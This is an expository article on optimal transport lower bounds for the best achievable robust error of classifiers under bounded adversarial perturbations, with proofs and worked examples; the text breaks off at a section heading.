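# Optimal transport lower bounds on achievable adversarial risk

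## What is the best achievable robust error?

Optimal transport lower bounds on adversarial risk limit how accurate any classifier can be when an attacker may alter its inputs slightly. They hold whatever the classifier's design or training, because they depend only on the data and on how much the attacker may change each input. Optimal transport, the mathematics behind them, began in the eighteenth century as the study of how to move earth with the least effort.

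Around 2013, researchers found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can change a neural network's answer. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists later cases outside the laboratory, including stickers that fool a stop-sign recogniser and voice commands that no human can hear. Engineers responded with many defences, but stronger attacks defeated most of them (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*). After so many failures, it is reasonable to ask how good a defence could be even in principle.

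### Error without an attacker

A classifier assigns a label to every input. Its error is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from a given distribution of labelled inputs. The Bayes risk is the smallest error that any classifier can achieve on that distribution. It exceeds zero when different classes can produce the same input.

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of sound and faulty parts, and a gauge gives one reading per part. Sound parts read 0 in 80% of cases and 1 in the other 20%. Faulty parts read 1 half the time and 3 half the time. Only a reading of 1 is ambiguous, because 25% of all parts are faulty and read 1, while 10% are sound and read 1. The best rule classifies every part that reads 1 as faulty, so it misclassifies 10% of all parts. This 10% is the Bayes risk, and no amount of data or computing power lowers it, because the reading lacks the information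 needed to tell these parts apart.

### An attacker with a budget

Now let someone tamper with the reading. The attacker knows the classifier, sees the input and its label, and may move the input by a distance of at most ε, the budget. Adversarial risk is the expected error when the attacker always picks the worst input within reach:

R_ε(f) = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here f is the classifier, x is the original input, y is its label, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The optimal adversarial risk, R*_ε, is the smallest value of R_ε(f) over all classifiers f. With a budget of zero the attacker cannot change x, so R*_0 is the Bayes risk.

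For the gauge one can work out R*_ε by hand.

| Budget ε | Optimal adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 10% |
| from 0.5 to just under 1 | 25% |
| from 1 to just under 1.5 | 35% |
| 1.5 or more | 50% |

When ε = 0.5, the attacker can change the reading to 0.5 for both sound parts that read 0 and faulty parts that read 1. These groups make up 40% and 25% of all parts, respectively. Whichever label a rule gives to 0.5, it misclassifies one of the groups, so its risk is at least 25%. The rule "sound below 2, faulty from 2 upwards" achieves this minimum. Without an attack, it makes more mistakes than the Bayes rule because it labels a reading of 1 sound instead of faulty. At ε = 1.5, the attacker can give every part the same reading, so no rule does better than a coin toss.

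For images, the distance d is nearly always the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of the change to the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change.

The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, fixed the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget is about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 levels. An attacker who spreads the ℓ2 budget evenly changes each number by about 0.009, a little over two steps, while one who concentrates it on a single number can shift that number by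 half the range. An ℓ∞ attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 covers an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, roughly 3.5 times the ℓ2 budget.

The budgets are much larger on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, because a nearly black-and-white image tolerates more noise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

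### What a floor is good for

The main defence is adversarial training, which perturbs a network's inputs during training to raise its loss. Computing the network's accuracy under the worst attack is intractable in general, so Croce and colleagues report its accuracy against a fixed set of four attacks. This is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. A verifier that proves robustness input by input gives a lower bound, which is often much too low.

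Determining R*_ε does not require measuring any network. It is the minimum adversarial risk over all measurable classifiers, so it cannot exceed the minimum over any smaller family, such as neural networks, as García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*.

Knowing R*_ε lets one split a network's robust error into a part that no classifier could avoid and a part due to the network and its training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench. The most robust on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 classified 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, so it fails on about a quarter of images under attack. If R*_ε at that budget were 20%, the model would be close to the best possible, and further work on it would gain little. If R*_ε were zero, the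 whole quarter would be due to the network and its training. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between trained networks and the lower bound grows with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. A lower bound also helps in choosing a budget. If R*_ε is close to the error of random guessing, the budget is too large for the task to mean much, and so are any rankings of defences at that budget.

### Which label counts

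After the attacker moves x to x′, the definition above compares the classifier's answer with the label of the original input x. One could instead compare it with the correct label of x′. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, named the first version "constant in the ball" risk and the second "exact in the ball" risk. Under the first, a robust classifier must give the same answer throughout the ball of radius ε around x. Under the second, it must agree with the true labelling at every point of that ball.

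The two definitions of risk can disagree completely. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the label is whether the number of ones is odd or even, and an attacker can flip one bit. Any flip changes the correct label. The true labelling therefore has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero, because it is always correct for the altered string, but a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%, because its answer for that string never matches the original label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case where the attacker can reach the whole space. The best classifier under constant-in-the-ball risk then gives the same answer everywhere, while the best under exact-in-the-ball risk is the true labelling.

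Under the exact version, the true labelling has zero risk for every distribution and budget, so there is no positive lower bound to compute. Learning can still be hard, however. Gourdeau and colleagues, who prefer this version, prove that without assumptions on the distribution, no learner can efficiently learn any nontrivial class of functions against an attacker who flips one bit. Their result concerns what a learner can find from a limited sample, whereas R*_ε is the lowest risk any classifier can achieve, whether or not a learner can find it. The exact version also assumes that every input has one true label, which fails for the gauge because a reading of 1 can come from either kind of part.

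Work on optimal transport bounds and the benchmarks both keep the original label for a perturbed input. A perturbation within the budget can change the true label, although the convention is usually defended on the grounds that the budget is too small for this, and Croce and colleagues state that they rely on budgets chosen with that aim. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ budget and asked people to label them. They counted an alteration as successful when at least about 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, an automated method succeeded on 21% of the digits and alterations by hand succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One network was proven to keep the original label on 87% of test digits at a budget of 0.4, but it agreed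 with the human labellers on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

This problem is milder for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. The human study was small. The images were made by attacking a very robust network, which tends to produce changes that mislead people too, so the share may well be lower under other attacks.

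When a 3 and a 5 are close enough for the attacker to turn both into the same image, that image has at most one true label, but a classifier that outputs that label is still counted as wrong on the other digit. Part of R*_ε can therefore consist of answers that a person would accept. R*_ε is the exact minimum of the robust error that benchmarks measure, so it shares any flaws in that measure.

### Piles of sand

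In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume at the least cost. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) treats the pile and the ditch as probability distributions by setting their volume to 1. A cost function c(x, x′) gives the cost of moving a unit of sand from x to x′.

Monge required all the sand at one spot to go to the same destination, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a pile that sits entirely at 0 cannot fill two half-size ditches at −1 and 1. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the sand at a spot to split. A plan is then a coupling, a joint distribution whose two marginals are the pile and the ditch, and it specifies how much sand goes from each x to each x′. The optimal transport cost is the smallest average cost over all couplings.

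Take the sound parts as the pile and the faulty parts as the ditch, and let every move cost 1, however short, while sand that stays put costs nothing. This is a cheapest coupling:

| | to faulty, reading 1 | to faulty, reading 3 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from sound, reading 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| from sound, reading 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the 0.2 of probability mass at reading 1 stays in place, so the transport cost is 0.8. A coupling that pairs sound and faulty parts independently leaves only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in place, so its cost is 0.9.

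With this cost function, the transport cost is also called the total variation distance, which is usually defined as the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. The event "the reading is 0" has probability 0.8 for sound parts and 0 for faulty parts. No event has a larger difference, so the distance is again 0.8.

Total variation fixes the Bayes risk when there are two equally likely classes, P and Q. A classifier amounts to a set A of inputs on which it answers "P". It errs on members of P outside A and on members of Q inside A, so its error is

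½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½[1 − (P(A) − Q(A))].

The best classifier maximizes P(A) − Q(A), and the maximum is the total variation distance, so the Bayes risk is (1 − total variation)/2. For the gauge, that is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 10%, as before. The sand that can stay in place is the mass the two classes share, where any classifier must be wrong about one class or the other.

The attacker also transports probability mass. García Trillos and García Trillos write the attacker's budget as a cost function that is zero for any move of up to ε and infinite for a longer move or a change of label. R*_ε has the same optimal transport formula as the Bayes risk, except that the transport cost is 1 only for moves longer than 2ε. Bhagoji and colleagues proved this in 2019 for two equally likely classes and any measurable classifier. In December of that year, Pydi and Jog's *Adversarial risk via optimal transport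 and optimal couplings* gave a simpler proof using a classical duality theorem of optimal transport.

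## Why does optimal transport give the best achievable error?

Two inputs from different classes conflict when the attacker can turn both into the same input. No classifier can get both right under attack. The best achievable error therefore depends on how much of one class can be paired with conflicting inputs from the other, and finding the pairing that matches the most is an optimal transport problem.

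Suppose that two classes, 0 and 1, are equally likely and that their inputs follow the distributions p0 and p1. If a pair of inputs costs 1 when they lie more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise, the transport cost is

D_ε(p0, p1) = min over couplings of P[ d(x, x′) > 2ε ]

The theorem is that

R*_ε = ½ [1 − D_ε(p0, p1)].

If D_ε is 1, conflicts are so rare that some classifier can reach zero adversarial risk, while if D_ε is 0, no classifier can do better than random guessing. The gauge example falls between these extremes. At ε = 0.5, the half of the faulty parts that read 1 conflict with every sound part, whether it reads 0 or 1. The other half read 3 and conflict with nothing. So D_ε is 0.5 and R*_ε is 25%, which matches the direct calculation.

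### Meeting halfway

The cost uses 2ε because the attacker can move each point by up to ε. If some input z lies within ε of both x and x′, the triangle inequality gives d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ 2ε, so points farther apart than 2ε never conflict. In the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, points at most 2ε apart always conflict, because their midpoint lies within ε of each. The midpoint of two images is also a valid image, since the average of two pixel values between 0 and 1 is between 0 and 1.

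This last step needs a space that has midpoints. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give the discrete metric, in which any two different points are at distance 1, as an example of a space without them. Suppose each class consists of a single point in this space, and let ε be 0.5. The attacker cannot move either point, so R*_ε is zero. But the distance between the points is not more than 2ε, so D_ε is zero and the formula gives 50%. Pydi and Jog state their general theorem without assuming midpoints, so this case contradicts it. Setting the cost to 1 when no input is within ε of both points, and 0 otherwise, fixes the problem. Bhagoji and colleagues define the cost this way, and it makes no difference in the norms that matter for images.

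### Counting errors in pairs

One half of the theorem, the lower bound on error, has a short proof. Suppose f is any classifier and (x, x′) is a pair drawn from any coupling of the two classes. If the points are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. f gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for one of the two points, so f makes at least one error on every such pair. The average number of errors per pair is therefore at least 1 − P[d(x, x′) > 2ε].

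That average is also equal to 2R_ε(f). Taken alone, x follows p0 and x′ follows p1, so the expected number of errors in a pair is the error rate on class 0 plus the error rate on class 1, and R_ε(f) is half of that sum. Therefore

R_ε(f) ≥ ½ (1 − P[d(x, x′) > 2ε])

for every classifier and every coupling. The cheapest coupling gives the strongest bound, which is ½(1 − D_ε).

The coupling is only a way to count errors. Inputs don't arrive in pairs, and the attacker doesn't need to know the coupling. A suboptimal coupling still gives a valid but weaker lower bound, which helps when the optimal one is hard to find. If a classifier's adversarial error equals the lower bound from some coupling, both the classifier and the coupling are optimal. Bhagoji and colleagues use this fact to solve the case of Gaussian classes exactly.

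### Six points on a line

Let class A consist of the points 0, 1 and 4 and class B of the points 0.5, 3.2 and 6, all equally likely, and let the attacker's budget be 0.5. The distances between the classes are:

| | B at 0.5 | B at 3.2 | B at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 6 |
| A at 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5 |
| A at 4 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2 |

Three of these distances are at most 2ε = 1, so there are three conflicts: 0 with 0.5, 1 with 0.5, and 4 with 3.2. The conflict graph has the six points as vertices and the conflicts as edges. It is bipartite, meaning every edge joins points from different classes.

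Pydi and Jog note that with equal numbers of equally likely points, some cheapest coupling pairs each point of A with exactly one point of B. Finding it means choosing the pairs so that as many as possible are conflicts. A set of edges that share no vertex is called a matching. The point 0.5 can pair with 0 or 1 but not both, so the largest matching here has two edges, for example 0 with 0.5 and 4 with 3.2. The remaining points, 1 and 6, must pair with each other at a cost of 1. So D_ε is 1/3, and R*_ε is ½(1 − 1/3) = 1/3, or two errors in six points.

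A classifier that predicts A below 2 and B from 2 upwards reaches this figure. The attacker can push 0 and 1 no higher than 1.5, and 3.2 and 6 no lower than 2.7, so the classifier still gets these four points right. It gets only 0.5 and 4 wrong.

Without an attacker, the best error is zero because the six points are all different. Giving every input the label of the nearest of the six points achieves this. But an attacker can move every point except 6 across a boundary, so under attack this rule makes five errors out of six, while a plain threshold makes two.

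The same table of distances gives R*_ε at every budget:

| Budget ε | Largest matching | R*_ε |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.25 to just under 0.4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| from 0.4 to just under 1.1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1.1 or more | 3 | 1/2 |

A larger budget can add conflicts without raising the lowest achievable error. At ε = 1, points 4 and 6 also conflict, but a matching can pair 4 with only one point, and the largest matching still has two edges.

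### From sets to classifiers

The remaining step is to show that classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the bound. Pydi and Jog do this by writing both the risk and the transport cost as optimization problems over sets.

Write S for the set of inputs that a classifier labels 1. Let the expansion S^ε contain every input within ε of S, and let the contraction S^−ε contain every input whose whole ball of radius ε lies inside S. The attacker beats the classifier on an input from class 0 exactly when some point of S is within reach, that is, when the input lies in S^ε. The classifier withstands the attack on an input from class 1 exactly when that input lies in S^−ε. Its adversarial risk is therefore

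½ [p0(S^ε) + 1 − p1(S^−ε)] = ½ (1 − [p1(S^−ε) − p0(S^ε)]),

and the best classifier makes p1(S^−ε) − p0(S^ε) as large as possible.

The transport cost has a similar form, by a result known as Strassen's theorem:

D_ε(p0, p1) = sup over sets T of [p1(T) − p0(T^2ε)].

D_ε is at least this large because the mass that class 1 has in T can pair at zero cost only with class 0 mass within 2ε of T. If p1(T) is greater than p0(T^2ε), the excess has to pair with class 0 mass farther away, at a cost of 1 per unit of mass. In the six-point example, with B as class 1, the set T = {3.2, 6} holds 2/3 of class B. The only class A point within distance 1 of T is 4, which holds 1/3 of class A. The excess is therefore 1/3, which equals D_ε.

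Kantorovich's duality theorem implies that some set always accounts for the whole cost, at least in the limit. By this theorem, the minimum transport cost equals the largest possible value of E[g(x′)] − E[f(x)], where x follows p0 and x′ follows p1, over all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) everywhere. These functions, called potentials, can be thought of as the prices of a haulier who buys sand at x for f(x) and sells it at x′ for g(x′), with a markup that never exceeds the cost of the trip.

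When the cost is always 0 or 1, the prices can stay between 0 and 1. Given g, the best choice of f(x) is then the highest value of g within distance 2ε of x. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, slice both functions by height. For a level s between 0 and 1, let T_s be the set where g exceeds s. Then f exceeds s exactly on the expansion of T_s by 2ε, so

E[g(x′)] − E[f(x)] = average over s of [p1(T_s) − p0(T_s^2ε)].

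Some slice is at least as good as the average of all slices, so a single set does as well as any pair of dual potentials. This proves Strassen's theorem.

The last step is to show that the supremum of p1(S^−ε) − p0(S^ε) over classifiers' sets S equals the supremum of p1(T) − p0(T^2ε) over sets T in Strassen's formula. Given any T, let the classifier answer 1 on S = T^ε, the set of points within ε of T. Every point of T has its whole ε-ball inside S, so T is contained in S^−ε. Expanding S by another ε gives T^2ε. Hence p1(S^−ε) − p0(S^ε) is at least p1(T) − p0(T^2ε). Conversely, given any classifier's set S, let T = S^−ε. Expanding T by ε gives a set inside S, so expanding it by 2ε gives a set inside S^ε. Hence p1(T) − p0(T^2ε) is at least p1(S^−ε) − p0(S^ε). The two suprema are therefore equal, which completes the proof.

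Contracting and expanding do not undo each other, so the argument needs containments instead of equalities. For example, expanding the set {0, 0.6} by 0.5 gives the interval from −0.5 to 1.1. Contracting that interval by 0.5 gives the interval from 0 to 0.6, which includes all the points between the original two. Contracting the original set first gives the empty set, which remains empty when expanded.

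For T = {3.2, 6}, the recipe in the proof gives a classifier that labels everything within 0.5 of 3.2 or 6 as B and everything else as A. Under attack, it misclassifies the points 0.5 and 4, as does the threshold at 2. For T = {6}, which gives the same value in Strassen's formula, the recipe's classifier gets 0.5 and 3.2 wrong, as does a threshold at 5.

The expansion of a Borel set may not be Borel, in which case its probability has no obvious meaning. In 2019 Pydi and Jog avoided this problem by considering only closed sets, whose expansions are also closed. Their later paper shows that the expansion of any Borel set is still measurable in a slightly wider sense, and that the infimum of the adversarial risk is the same over closed sets as over all Borel sets.

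### Classifiers as prices

Bhagoji and colleagues prove the theorem without expansions by constructing potentials directly from a classifier. They define a degraded version of the classifier, which gives an input x a label only if the original gives that label to everything the attacker can reach from x, and abstains otherwise. The degraded version is right on x exactly when the original is right under every attack on x.

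For a class 0 input x, let f(x) be 0 if the degraded classifier is right and 1 otherwise. For a class 1 input x′, let g(x′) be 1 if the degraded classifier is right and 0 otherwise. At most one answer in a conflicting pair is right, so g(x′) − f(x) is at most 0, which is the pair's cost. For any other pair, the difference is at most 1, which is also the pair's cost. These functions are therefore valid potentials, and their value, E[g(x′)] − E[f(x)], equals 1 − 2R_ε. So every classifier gives a pair of potentials, and the lower its risk, the higher their value.

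The converse is harder because the best potentials might not come from any classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues start from an optimal coupling and follow chains of conflicts through it. For finite datasets, the chains give a proof of the 1931 König–Egerváry theorem, which states that in a bipartite graph, the number of edges in the largest matching equals the number of vertices in the smallest vertex cover (a set of vertices that touches every edge).

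The points that a classifier gets wrong under attack form a vertex cover of the conflict graph, since every conflict contains at least one of them. The points outside any vertex cover have no conflicts with one another, so a classifier can give each of them its correct label throughout its ball and err only on points in the cover. The smallest possible number of errors is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover. With n points in each class and a largest matching of m edges, D_ε is 1 − m/n and R*_ε is m/(2n).

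The chains show which points to give up. In the six-point example, one matching pairs 0 with 0.5 and 4 with 3.2, which leaves the class A point 1 without a partner.

1. Protect 1. It conflicts with 0.5, so give up 0.5.
2. The partner of 0.5 is 0, which the classifier can now protect as well, because its only conflict was with 0.5.
3. No further conflicts lead onwards, and the chain ends. Of the remaining pair, 3.2 and 4, give up 4.

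The result is the threshold at 2. If the chain starts instead from 6, the unpaired point of class B, it ends there because 6 has no conflicts. The classifier then protects 6 and all of class A but leaves 0.5 and 3.2 unprotected, as the threshold at 5 does.

A chain that begins at an unpaired point of A cannot end at an unpaired point of B. If it did, shifting every partner along the chain by one place would add a pair, so the matching would not have been the largest. Bhagoji and colleagues extend this argument to continuous distributions, where an optimal coupling has the corresponding property that rearranging finitely many of its pairs never lowers the total transport cost. They also prove that some classifier attains the minimum, under mild conditions on the attacker's reach.

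This argument depends on the conflict graph being bipartite. With three or more classes, the graph may not be bipartite, and the attacker may be able to make three points of different classes identical at once, so pairings alone no longer determine the best achievable error.

### How D_ε behaves

The theorem implies that no classifier beats random guessing when D_ε is zero. Pydi and Jog prove that this happens exactly when W_∞(p0, p1) ≤ 2ε, where the ∞-Wasserstein distance W_∞ is the smallest distance δ for which some coupling moves no mass farther than δ. So R*_ε is 50% exactly when ε is at least W_∞(p0, p1)/2. On a line, pairing the points in order minimizes the longest move. For the six points, this pairs 0 with 0.5, 1 with 3.2 and 4 with 6. The longest move is 2.2, and R*_ε does reach 50% at ε = 1.1.

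W_∞ depends on the worst-placed mass, so a single outlier can keep it large. If a far-off point is added to a class of a thousand points, R*_ε stays slightly below 50% until the budget is very large. In practice, robust classification is useless at much smaller budgets.

More familiar distances give cruder bounds. For p ≥ 1, the p-Wasserstein distance W_p is the p-th root of the smallest average of d(x, x′)^p over all couplings. Markov's inequality bounds the probability that a positive quantity exceeds a threshold by its average divided by the threshold. Applied to d(x, x′)^p and the threshold (2ε)^p, it gives

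P[d(x, x′) > 2ε] ≤ E[d(x, x′)^p] / (2ε)^p,

and so

R*_ε ≥ ½ [1 − (W_p(p0, p1) / 2ε)^p].

For the six points, W_1 is about 1.57. At ε = 0.5 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. At ε = 1 it is 11% for p = 1 and 12% for p = 2, while R*_ε is 33%. The bounds are loose because they weight pairs by distance. A pair at twice the allowed distance adds 2 to W_1/(2ε) but only 1 to D_ε, and pairs well within reach of each other still add something when they should add nothing. Pydi and Jog work with D_ε itself because they consider these bounds often too loose for practical use.

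At ε = 0, D_ε is the total variation distance. For ε > 0 it is not a distance, because it can be zero for two different distributions and it violates the triangle inequality. For example, take three classes concentrated at the points 0, 2ε and 4ε. The attacker can make the middle class look like either neighbour, so D_ε between the middle class and each neighbour is 0. The attacker cannot make the outer two classes look like each other, so D_ε between them is 1. The transport cost also jumps from 0 to 1 when the distance between two points exceeds 2ε, so a tiny shift in the data can change D_ε a great deal. Standard optimal transport results that assume a continuous cost or a true distance therefore do not apply to D_ε.

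### If the attacker goes first

So far the attacker has known the classifier before choosing where to move each input. Pydi and Jog show that this knowledge does not change the value of the game. In a space with midpoints, D_ε(p0, p1) is the smallest total variation distance between any two distributions that the attacker can make from p0 and p1 by moving mass no farther than ε. The attacker can therefore choose the moves first, to make the classes overlap as much as possible, and then reveal them. The classifier's best response is the Bayes classifier for the altered classes, and its error is ½(1 − D_ε), the same as when the attacker moves second.

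For the six points, the attacker moves 0 and 0.5 to 0.25, moves 3.2 and 4 to 3.6, and leaves the other two alone. This puts class A at 0.25, 1 and 3.6, and class B at 0.25, 3.6 and 6. The classes now share the positions 0.25 and 3.6, and any rule makes at least two errors because it must give both points at a shared position the same label.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) proves a closely related formula and uses it to recommend replacing adversarial training with ordinary training on data that an attacker has already altered. The formula does not justify this advice, because it gives only the error of the best classifier on the altered data, and a classifier can be optimal on that data and still be fragile. For example, a rule that answers B at exactly 3.6 and 6 and A everywhere else makes two errors on the six altered points, which is optimal.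 It makes four against an attacker who can respond to it, because a tiny shift makes it answer A on each point of class B, and the attacker can still move 4 to 3.6. Altered data would have to cover far more of each ball to rule out such classifiers.

### Unequal classes

Real classes are seldom equally common. Suppose class 0 is T times as likely as class 1, with T at least 1. Class 0 then has more mass than class 1 can pair with, and the attacker's interest lies in choosing which part of it to use. Pydi and Jog generalise Strassen's theorem to distributions of unequal mass and obtain

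R*_ε = 1/(T + 1) · [1 − min D_ε(q, p1)],

where the minimum runs over all probability distributions q that fit inside T·p0, meaning that q never puts more mass on a set than T·p0 does. The distribution q is the portion of class 0 that pairs with class 1. The rest of class 0 pairs with nothing and forces no errors. Since D_ε is never negative, R*_ε is at most 1/(T + 1), the error of always answering with the common class.

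If class A in the six-point example is twice as likely as class B, each point of A has probability 2/9 and each point of B has probability 1/9. All of the mass at 0.5 and 3.2 can pair with conflicting mass in class A, and the mass at 6 cannot, so the minimum of D_ε is still 1/3. The formula gives R*_ε = 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9. The two thresholds no longer tie. The threshold at 5 errs on 0.5 and 3.2, for a risk of 2/9, while the threshold at 2 errs on 0.5 and 4, for a risk of 3/9. The best robust classifier tends to err on rare points, so a smaller class has a higher error rate.

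García Trillos and Murray handle unequal classes differently. They treat an input together with its label as a single point and couple the whole data distribution with a copy of itself in which every label is swapped. A pair costs 0 if its labels agree and its inputs are at most 2ε apart, and 1 otherwise. R*_ε is then ½(1 − the minimum cost), whatever the class probabilities. Labels that agree after the swap differed before it, so the zero-cost pairs are exactly the conflicts, and each conflict appears twice, once from each side. In the example with unequal classes, the zero-cost pairs carry a mass of 2/9 in each direction, so the minimum cost is 5/9 and the formula again gives 2/9. For equally likely classes, the minimum cost is D_ε.

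### Attacks without a distance

Some attackers are awkward to describe by a distance, such as one who may erase a few pixels of a road sign. Bhagoji and colleagues handle them by giving each input x a set N(x) of inputs that the attacker can produce from it. Two points conflict when their sets overlap, and the cost is 1 when they do not. The theorem still holds, provided that the sets are closed, never empty, and do not suddenly grow as x changes slightly.

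Dohmatob describes an attack by listing the pairs of inputs that the attacker can exchange, and assigns a cost of 1 to every other pair. Every classifier then has error at least (1 − C)/2, where C is the transport cost, and a version of Strassen's theorem expresses C in terms of sets. For general attacks the bound need not be exact. If the attacker can move each input a distance of at most ε, the list contains the pairs at most ε apart. It omits pairs that the attacker can make identical only by moving both points. For the six points at ε = 0.5, the list contains only the pairs (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), so the largest matching has a single edge and the bound is 1/6, while the true value is 1/3.

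The approach still gives a useful estimate when little is known about the data beyond how tightly each class clusters. Suppose that each class has a centre, that the centres are a distance m apart, and that at most a fraction α(t) of either class lies farther than t from its centre. If two points from different classes are more than 2ε apart, at least one of them must be farther than ε − m/2 from its own centre. So D_ε is at most 2α(ε − m/2), whichever coupling one uses, and

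R*_ε ≥ ½ − α(ε − m/2)

once ε is at least m/2. This is Dohmatob's argument with 2ε in the cost; his own version, with ε, needs about twice the budget for the same conclusion. For Gaussian classes α falls off exponentially in the square of the distance, so once the budget has passed half the gap between the centres by a few multiples of the typical spread, every classifier is close to guessing.

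## What does the best robust classifier look like in cases that can be solved exactly?

Without an attacker, the best classifier chooses the most likely label for each input separately. Under attack, the label at one point affects the error on every input within ε of it. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) point out in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that nobody has found a similar point-by-point rule for minimizing the adversarial risk. For some simple distributions, though, the best robust classifier has an exact formula.

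Pydi and Jog solve such cases by guessing a coupling and a classifier. The coupling gives an upper bound on D_ε and the classifier gives a lower bound, so if the bounds are equal, both guesses are optimal. The classifier is usually easy to guess, but the coupling is hard.

### Two Gaussians of equal spread

Suppose each example is a single number drawn from one of two equally likely classes. Both classes follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with standard deviation σ. Class 0 has mean μ0 and class 1 has a larger mean μ1. Q(t) denotes the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

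The natural guess for the classifier is a threshold halfway between the means. The attacker beats it on a class 0 input that lies above the midpoint minus ε, and on a class 1 input that lies below the midpoint plus ε. Both events have the same probability, so the adversarial risk is

Q( (μ1 − μ0)/(2σ) − ε/σ ).

Pydi and Jog's coupling shifts class 0 inputs by exactly 2ε toward μ1, moving only as much mass as fits under the class 1 curve, and pairs the rest arbitrarily at a cost of 1. Shifting every input by μ1 − μ0 would turn one bell curve exactly into the other, which is optimal for the Wasserstein distances, but here every pair would cost 1 if the means are more than 2ε apart. After a shift of 2ε, the means are μ1 − μ0 − 2ε apart, and the two curves share an area of 2Q((μ1 − μ0)/(2σ) − ε/σ). The mass in that area has zero transport cost, so D_ε is at most 1 minus the area, and R*_ε is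 at least half of it. The midpoint threshold has exactly this risk, so both the threshold and the coupling are optimal.

For means of 0 and 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the full shift costs 1, while the partial shift costs 0.31.

With means at −1 and 1 and σ = 1, the smallest achievable error is 15.9% with no attacker, 30.9% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1. The best threshold stays at 0 up to ε = 1, where the attacker can make the two classes coincide by moving each a distance of 1 towards the other. Beyond that budget, the best classifier changes abruptly to one that ignores the input and always gives the same answer. At ε = 1.5 this classifier has a risk of 50%, while the threshold at 0 has a risk of 69%.

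The result carries over to many dimensions if the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and the classes spread equally in all directions. Only the line through the two means matters, and the best boundary is the plane halfway between them. In this setting robustness does not reduce accuracy, because the Bayes classifier is also the most robust one until the attacker's budget is so large that no classifier does better than guessing.

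### When one class is rarer

That harmony depends on equal class sizes. Let the means be −μ and μ with σ = 1, and let class 1 have probability π. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best robust classifier is still a threshold, provided ε is below μ, but that it sits at

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(μ − ε)),

so it moves farther towards the rare class as the budget grows.

Their proof uses the fact that, among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-line gains the least probability when expanded by ε. They wrote that it was unclear whether optimal transport could give the same result, but a short argument shows that it can. Consider an attacker who moves every class 1 input down by ε and every class 0 input up by ε. Against this attacker, no classifier can beat the Bayes risk for two Gaussians with means −(μ − ε) and μ − ε. A threshold achieves this risk even against an attacker who can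 move each input by up to ε in either direction, because the strongest attack on a threshold is to move inputs towards it. The formula is the Bayes threshold for the closer pair of means.

Take μ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a rare class with probability 0.2. The threshold moves from 0.69 to 1.39.

| | Bayes threshold, 0.69 | Best robust threshold, 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 11.2% | 13.7% |
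| Error under attack | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| Share of the rare class missed without attack | 38% | 65% |

Under attack, the Bayes threshold does worse than a rule that always predicts the common class, which is wrong 20% of the time. The best threshold does slightly better than that rule, but almost all of its errors are on the rare class.

Unlike the translation argument, the geometric proof shows that for any classifier, some threshold does at least as well both with and without the attacker. Thresholds from 0.69 to 1.39 therefore cover all the best tradeoffs between error with and without the attacker, and no network can do better than any of them on both errors.

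### Splitting the mean

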